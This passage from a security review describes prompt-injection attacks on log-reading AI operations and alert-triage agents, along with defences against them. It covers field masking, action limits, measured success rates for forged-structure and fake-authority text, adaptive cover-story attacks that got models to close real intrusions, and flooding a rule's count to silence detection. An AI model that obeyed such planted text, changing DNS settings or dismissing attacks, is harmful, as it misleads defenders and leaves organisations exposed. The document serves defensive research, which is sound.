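Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text before the agent sees the log. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application, then searches the logs for it. An outsider can fill any field where the marker appears. AIOpsShield builds a template for each log entry that has such a field. When the agent later asks for logs, AIOpsShield replaces those fields with labels such as "User#12".

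The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username caused 50 errors. The original log stays intact for human investigators. The researchers repeated their attacks on all three test applications with this defence in place, and none succeeded.

The defence depends on finding every field that an outsider can fill. The three applications needed 12, 84 and 132 templates, and a software update that adds an error message may require another one. A language model writes the patterns for less structured entries, and the researchers recommend that people check those patterns.

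AIOpsShield mostly keeps text written by an attacker from reaching the agent through the logs, though an attacker can still influence the agent by changing how many errors it sees. It suits agents that repair faults, because they rarely need to know exactly what a user typed. In a security log, however, that text may be the evidence. An analyst asking why the firewall blocked a request will learn less from the placeholder "User-Agent#16" than from the header itself.

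### Limiting what the agent can do

If the agent has to read the attacker's text, the operator can still restrict what the agent does. Suppose the system allows only certain actions without approval, and nothing in the log can change which ones. An attacker who controls the agent completely can then directly cause only those actions. This limit holds even if the model fails to recognise the attack.

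| Remedy | Does the agent still read the attacker's text? | What the text can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Yes | False reports, and leaks if the agent has a way to send data out |
| Human approval of changes | Yes | Any change that the reviewer wrongly approves |
| Checks on proposed commands | Yes | Any action that the policy permits |
| No outbound network access | Yes | Harmful changes through services the agent may use |
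| Masking attacker-controlled fields | Only where a template is missing | Reactions to the number or type of entries |

**Read-only tools** give the firmest protection against unwanted changes. Shah points out that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't grant anyone extra permissions or run an attacker's program. But the attack Tenable proposed on Gemini Cloud Assist would have needed only read permission and a link to carry the data out. The protection also disappears if another agent acts on the report, as the coding agent did with Seer's analysis, so the operator has to consider what all the connected agents can do together.

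**Human approval** lets the agent prepare a change without making it. Tenet recommends requiring approval for every command, while Shah would require it only for changes. Shah's version seems better, because someone who has to approve dozens of harmless queries will probably stop reading them carefully.

The reviewer can still be fooled. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, agents added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. These details made the attacker's explanation look well researched. The reviewer should therefore see the log entry behind a proposed change and who could have written each field. Few people would approve new DNS settings if they could see that the suggestion came from the User-Agent header of a blocked request.

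**Checks on proposed commands** can handle routine cases without a person. Shah suggests allowing read-only commands, sending changes to a person, and blocking shell commands and permission changes. Shah expects this to stop most of the attacks in *LogJack* but didn't test it as a complete defence. Recognising dangerous commands by their wording is unreliable, as Shah says of the test's own patterns, so a short list of permitted actions is safer than a long list of forbidden ones. The check should receive only the command, not the agent's reasons for it, because the attacker's text could influence the check through those reasons.

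**Blocking outbound network access** stops the agent from downloading an attacker's program or sending credentials to an unknown server. Tenet recommends it as a default, and it would have helped in the Datadog and Sentry demonstrations. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Cloudflare attack, because the agent changed the DNS settings through Cloudflare's own interface, which it needed for legitimate work.

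The same limits are useful for agents that read other material from outsiders. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown lists support tickets, fraud alerts and abuse-report mailboxes among the possible attack routes. Securing each one could take a company a long time. It is quicker to start by removing the agent's permission to change anything that would be hard to undo, such as DNS settings, access rights and stored data.

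## Language models that judge alerts from log text

A language model that can't run commands can still cause analysts to miss an intrusion. If it triages alerts, the ones it closes may never reach an analyst. If it writes summaries, an analyst may rely on one that omits the attack. To cause either failure, an attacker only needs the model to misjudge a log entry that the attacker partly wrote.

### Planted text in labels, summaries and advice

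Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text causes such misjudgements. For each test they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing. They added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of those 120 entries. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini from 2024, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They ran 48 tests, one for each combination of three tasks, four kinds of planted text and four levels of defence.

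Half of the tests used commands, which rarely worked. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label, though they misled up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Commands made to look like encoded data failed on every task.

The other tests used false claims of authority, such as a note that seems to come from the security team, or forged structure, in which a fake marker makes the log entry appear to end and a made-up verdict follows. The table shows how often they succeeded:

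| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with keyword filter | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
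| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Fixed answers make the model choose from a few prepared labels or sentences. In the labelling task, they did worse than marking alone against false authority, and the gap between 15% and 33% is too large to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model reads the claim before the restriction applies, and that being forced to choose then makes it more likely to answer "benign". This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

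Forged structure in log entries made 96% of the summaries produced without defenses misleading. These summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. None explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitoring program that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them all.

The average attack success rate across all tasks and kinds of text fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages make every defence look better than it is, because half of the tests used commands that rarely worked even without a defence. If the attacker picks the most effective text for each task, the average is 68% without a defence, 30% with fixed answers and 26% with the keyword filter. By this measure, the filter is slightly better than fixed answers, but neither is good enough to let the model close alerts by itself.

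The exact rates, including Pandey and Bhujang's, may not apply to newer models. They also built a simple program that imitates a model's answers, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that plain commands would fool an undefended classifier 92% of the time, but the real model's rate was zero. In a test of log summaries with five open models, Emerging Evaluations Project counted 362 successful attacks in 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, although some of those runs never showed the model the planted text.

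### Attacks lost without any planted text

A triage model can also close real attacks when nobody is trying to mislead it. In the November preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured this in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. The simulation follows Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure.

In Canale's pipeline, rules and statistical baselines turn events into signals. A fusion stage then combines the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score and raises an alert when the score is high enough. The language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as the person's role and usual hours. It outputs a verdict of "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and a confidence from 0 to 1. In the unrestricted version, a "benign" verdict with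 a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counted an attack as lost only if the model closed all of them. The fusion stage had detected 39 attacks and raised 32.7 false positives a day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, cut the false positives to 2.7 a day but lost 17 of the attacks (44%). The larger Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3 a day but lost 12 attacks (31%).

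Gemini 4 therefore lost about one attack for every four false positives it removed. That ratio depends on the simulation's attack rate, which is about 49 a day for 200 employees. If attacks were rarer, the model would remove many more false positives for each attack lost, but it could still lose the same share of attacks.

The losses came from the models' wrong conclusions about real events, not from invented evidence. Every event the answers cited was in the alert.

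In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with models that search the logs themselves. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave the models 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Using five common ways of organising their reasoning, the models missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the method.

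The models often took an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When searches found no surrounding activity, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An attacker who leaves few other traces would benefit from this without writing any text for the model to read. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

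Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence for closing an alert than for sending it to an analyst. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, barely more than the 18.0% that came from attacks.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Simply passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, slightly more than the three agents did, with no false positives. The sample is therefore a poor guide to how the system would handle harder cases. The failures of the five ordinary methods also look worse, since they missed attacks that were easy to separate from harmless activity.

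### An attacker who sees the verdicts and retries

Canale also tested an attacker, played by a second language model, that learns from each verdict. The attacker wrote a text, saw whether the triage model closed the case, and tried again. It could add text only to fields that an intruder normally controls, such as a program name, a command line, a User-Agent header or the stated reason for emergency access.

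The policy layer in the table is a fixed rule outside the model. It lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the fusion stage's risk score is below 0.9.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks examined | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed after 1 attempt | 22% | 17% |
| After 4 attempts | 37% | 17% |
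| After 8 attempts | 56% | – |
| After 4 attempts, with the policy layer | 22% | 8% |
| After 8 attempts, with the policy layer | 30% | – |

The policy layer roughly halved the attacker's success rate. For Gemini 4, however, the difference between 17% and 8% is only two attacks out of 24.

Retrying helped less than the earlier calculation for the prompt filter would suggest. If attempts were independent, a 22% success rate per attempt would give 87% after eight attempts, and 17% would give 52% after four. The measured figures are lower because some attacks were much easier to explain away than others. Gemini 4 closed four cases on the first attempt and no more after that.

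An operator who compared alerts over time would probably also notice the retries, because more than 80% of the attempts made the triage model call the case malicious. A real intruder would not normally see the verdicts either, but could rehearse on a private copy of the same commercial model. Planted texts can also work on models they were not written for. Canale tested the texts written against the Gemini models on a small model fine-tuned for triage. That model closed 5 of 34 attacks without planted text and 11 when the attacker could choose among the borrowed texts.

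### Why explanations worked and commands didn't

Fixed commands had almost no effect in Canale's simulation, as in the labelling tests by Pandey and Bhujang. When Canale put them in every field the attacker could write, they led Flash-Lite to close one attack and leave open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none. Commands may still work in other settings. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in fields such as User-Agent headers and web addresses. According to Canale, these instructions succeeded up to 88% of the time.

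The texts that worked on the Gemini models were cover stories. They presented the intrusion as approved debugging, a routine health check, or maintenance with a ticket number, and contained no instructions for the model.

A command addressed to a language model does not belong in a program's name, so finding one there is a sign of an attack. A reason for unusual activity is less suspicious, because engineers do write such reasons in these fields, and the triage model has to decide whether the activity was legitimate. Canale instructed the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but concludes that this "does not stop content that is data". False error explanations misled agents in much the same way in tests by Pasquini and colleagues.

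A better defence would be to check the explanation against a source the attacker can't write to. The model should give no weight to a ticket number until software has found the ticket and confirmed that it covers the person, machine and time in the alert. The same goes for a claim that the operations team approved the work. If no such record exists, the model should have to treat the explanation as missing.

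### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale's recommended pipeline limits the model's authority before it reads anything:

1. A signal with a severity score of at least 0.9, from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, goes straight to an analyst.
2. An alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 also goes to an analyst, without a call to the model.
3. The model judges the remaining alerts and can close one only if it answers "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

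Like the limits on agents that execute commands, the first two steps work even if the model fails to recognise an attack.

The detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks over three simulated two-day periods. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdicts. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on those verdicts, and the model lost none of them while cutting false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

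The pipeline links related people, devices and services, so a signal about a laptop also raises the risk assigned to its owner. One attack therefore often leads to alerts in several places. This makes a cover story less useful, because the attacker may not control any text in some of those alerts.

The linking seems to have helped more than the restrictions on the model. When Canale removed the restrictions but kept the improved detection stage, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 attacks (3%), compared with 31% in the earlier experiment with a simpler detection stage. The restrictions prevented those four losses but added 2.5 false positives a day, or about three for each attack saved. That is a good trade, but an operator who added the same restrictions to a weak detection stage shouldn't expect the same result. For Flash-Lite behind the simpler stage, the policy layer only reduced the losses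 from 17 attacks to 11.

The restrictions also ensure that 102 of the 127 attacks would reach an analyst even if an attacker controlled every answer the model gave. The result for the other 25 is less certain, because losing none of them would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14% if their outcomes were independent. In three new simulations that Canale generated after settling the design, the model lost four of the 128 attacks that the detection stage had found.

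Canale also tested the retrying attacker against the full pipeline. Only eight of the 25 exposed attacks had a field the attacker could write to. The attacker tried seven and hid none, though Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them. Gemini 4 closed the eighth attack's alert without any planted text when Canale scored it again, after keeping it the first time. Seven attacks are too few to show that the design resists this attacker.

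Many more attacks never reached the model. Canale had set the rules' exceptions using 16 types of attack and written the other ten types afterwards. In the first three simulations, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the original 16 types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the ten later types (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither number. An operator who measures a pipeline only on known attacks will greatly overestimate how many new ones it catches.

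Performance may be even worse on real logs, because the simulated logs cover every layer of the company's systems and come with complete tables linking people to devices. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lack those tables, Canale's detectors raised only one correct alert about the test intruders when limited to 100 false positives a day.

### When the stated confidence means nothing

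The third step in the pipeline relies on the model's own confidence score. Canale fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts so that a company could run triage without sending its logs to Google. Every training answer gave a confidence of 0.9, and the tuned model learned to output 0.9 every time, so the confidence requirement stopped nothing. In the full pipeline, one version of this model lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks.

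Training can also teach a model to close too much. After the first round of fine-tuning, Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point, and sending it for review earned nothing. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and sending it for review earned half a point. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected reward for closing it is

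(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p,

and the expected reward for review is 0.5p. Closing pays better whenever p is below 0.4. No security team would want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, but this reward favours it.

After this training, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of attack alerts of types it had not trained on, compared with 36% before. Canale presents the reward as a possible but unproven explanation. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points should have lowered the break-even probability to about 0.15, but two runs gave mixed results. A second pass of ordinary fine-tuning reduced wrongful closures to 13%.

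Canale suggests calculating the confidence from something other than the model's text, such as the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts with known outcomes. This would at least restore some variation for the third step to act on. It wouldn't stop a convincing cover story, which can raise the probability of "benign" as well as the confidence the model writes down.

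### A count that can silence a rule

An attacker's words can't directly lower the risk score, but the number of recorded events can. Each signal starts with a severity score s, and the fusion stage reduces it to a weight

w = s/(1 + f/10),

where f is the number of times a day that the rule fires. (This f is a number and has nothing to do with the prompt filter's procedure f.) The stage then updates the risk r of the person, device or service concerned:

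r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

The risk halves every six hours. An alert requires r to be at least 0.7, plus either signals from two different rules or a single signal with a weight of at least 0.5.

The formula discounts rules that fire constantly because most of their alerts come from ordinary work. In Canale's tests, this formula raised 30 false positives a day, while a version whose discount grows only logarithmically raised 290. Both detected 62% of attacks.

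However, f comes from earlier events, so it is a read-back path even though the fusion stage reads no text. Masking every attacker-controlled field would not close this path. The prompt filter's counter of blocked prompts also used only numbers, but it could only make the filter stricter, whereas a higher count here makes the detector less sensitive.

For a severe signal with s = 0.9, the weight falls to exactly 0.5 when

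0.9/(1 + f/10) = 0.5, so f = 8.

If the rule fires more than eight times a day, it can no longer raise an alert without support from another rule:

| Firings a day | Weight of one signal | What the rule can do without another rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | Sends the signal straight to an analyst |
| 5 | 0.60 | Raises an alert if it soon fires again on the same device |
| 8 | 0.50 | Raises an alert if it soon fires again on the same device |
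| 9 | 0.47 | Nothing |
| 300 | 0.03 | Nothing |

A rule loses its direct route to an analyst even earlier, at five firings a day, so it can lose both of its independent ways of reaching a person within a narrow range of firing rates.

In a test without a deliberate flood, Canale saw the effect of a high count. One rule fires the first time a program runs in the company. When employees installed no extra new software, the fusion stage detected 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. With 300 new harmless programs a day it detected 5%, and with 3,000 it detected 4%. The number of false positives hardly changed, so analysts could not have told from their workload that the pipeline was missing nearly all of these attacks.

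Adding a malware classifier that examines the program file itself brought detection back to 93% at 300 new programs a day. At 3,000 a day, detection fell to 75%, because the classifier's signals became frequent too and the same formula discounted them. When its alerts went directly to analysts, the classifier caught 95% at both levels, with 1.6 to 5.3 false positives a day. But when Canale used harmless programs built with tools absent from the classifier's training data, the classifier raised between 57 and 539 false positives a day.

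Canale did not test an attacker who sets off a rule on purpose, so what follows is inferred from the formula. If an outsider can trigger the rule with a web request, they could make it fire nine times in seconds. To flood the rule about new programs, the attacker would need to control one machine and run many slightly different copies of a harmless program. Firings are counted per rule, not per machine, so noise on one machine could hide an attack on another. Flooding works only if the pipeline keeps updating the count while it is in use.

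The first few alerts would still reach analysts, who could notice something was wrong. But they would find nothing harmful behind the alerts and might dismiss them as the result of a faulty program. By the time the real attack triggered the rule, its signals would carry too little weight.

An attack that triggers two rules is harder to hide. If each rule fires nine times a day, two signals with a weight of 0.47 each still produce a risk of 0.72 and raise an alert. At ten firings a day, the weights drop to 0.45 and the risk falls just below the 0.70 threshold, so there is no alert unless one of the rules fires again. The attacker has to know which rules the attack will trigger and flood both, but needs only one extra firing of each per day.

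An operator could fix f in each reviewed release instead of updating it from live events. This fits the write-only design, but a new software rollout would cause many false positives until the next release. As a smaller change, the operator could count the different devices that trigger a rule instead of counting every firing. One compromised machine could add only 1 to the count, although a company-wide rollout would still raise the count. For a short list of the most severe rules, the operator could drop the frequency condition and send every signal to an analyst. A flood of signals would then fill the analysts' queue, so they would need to group repeated signals from the same source.
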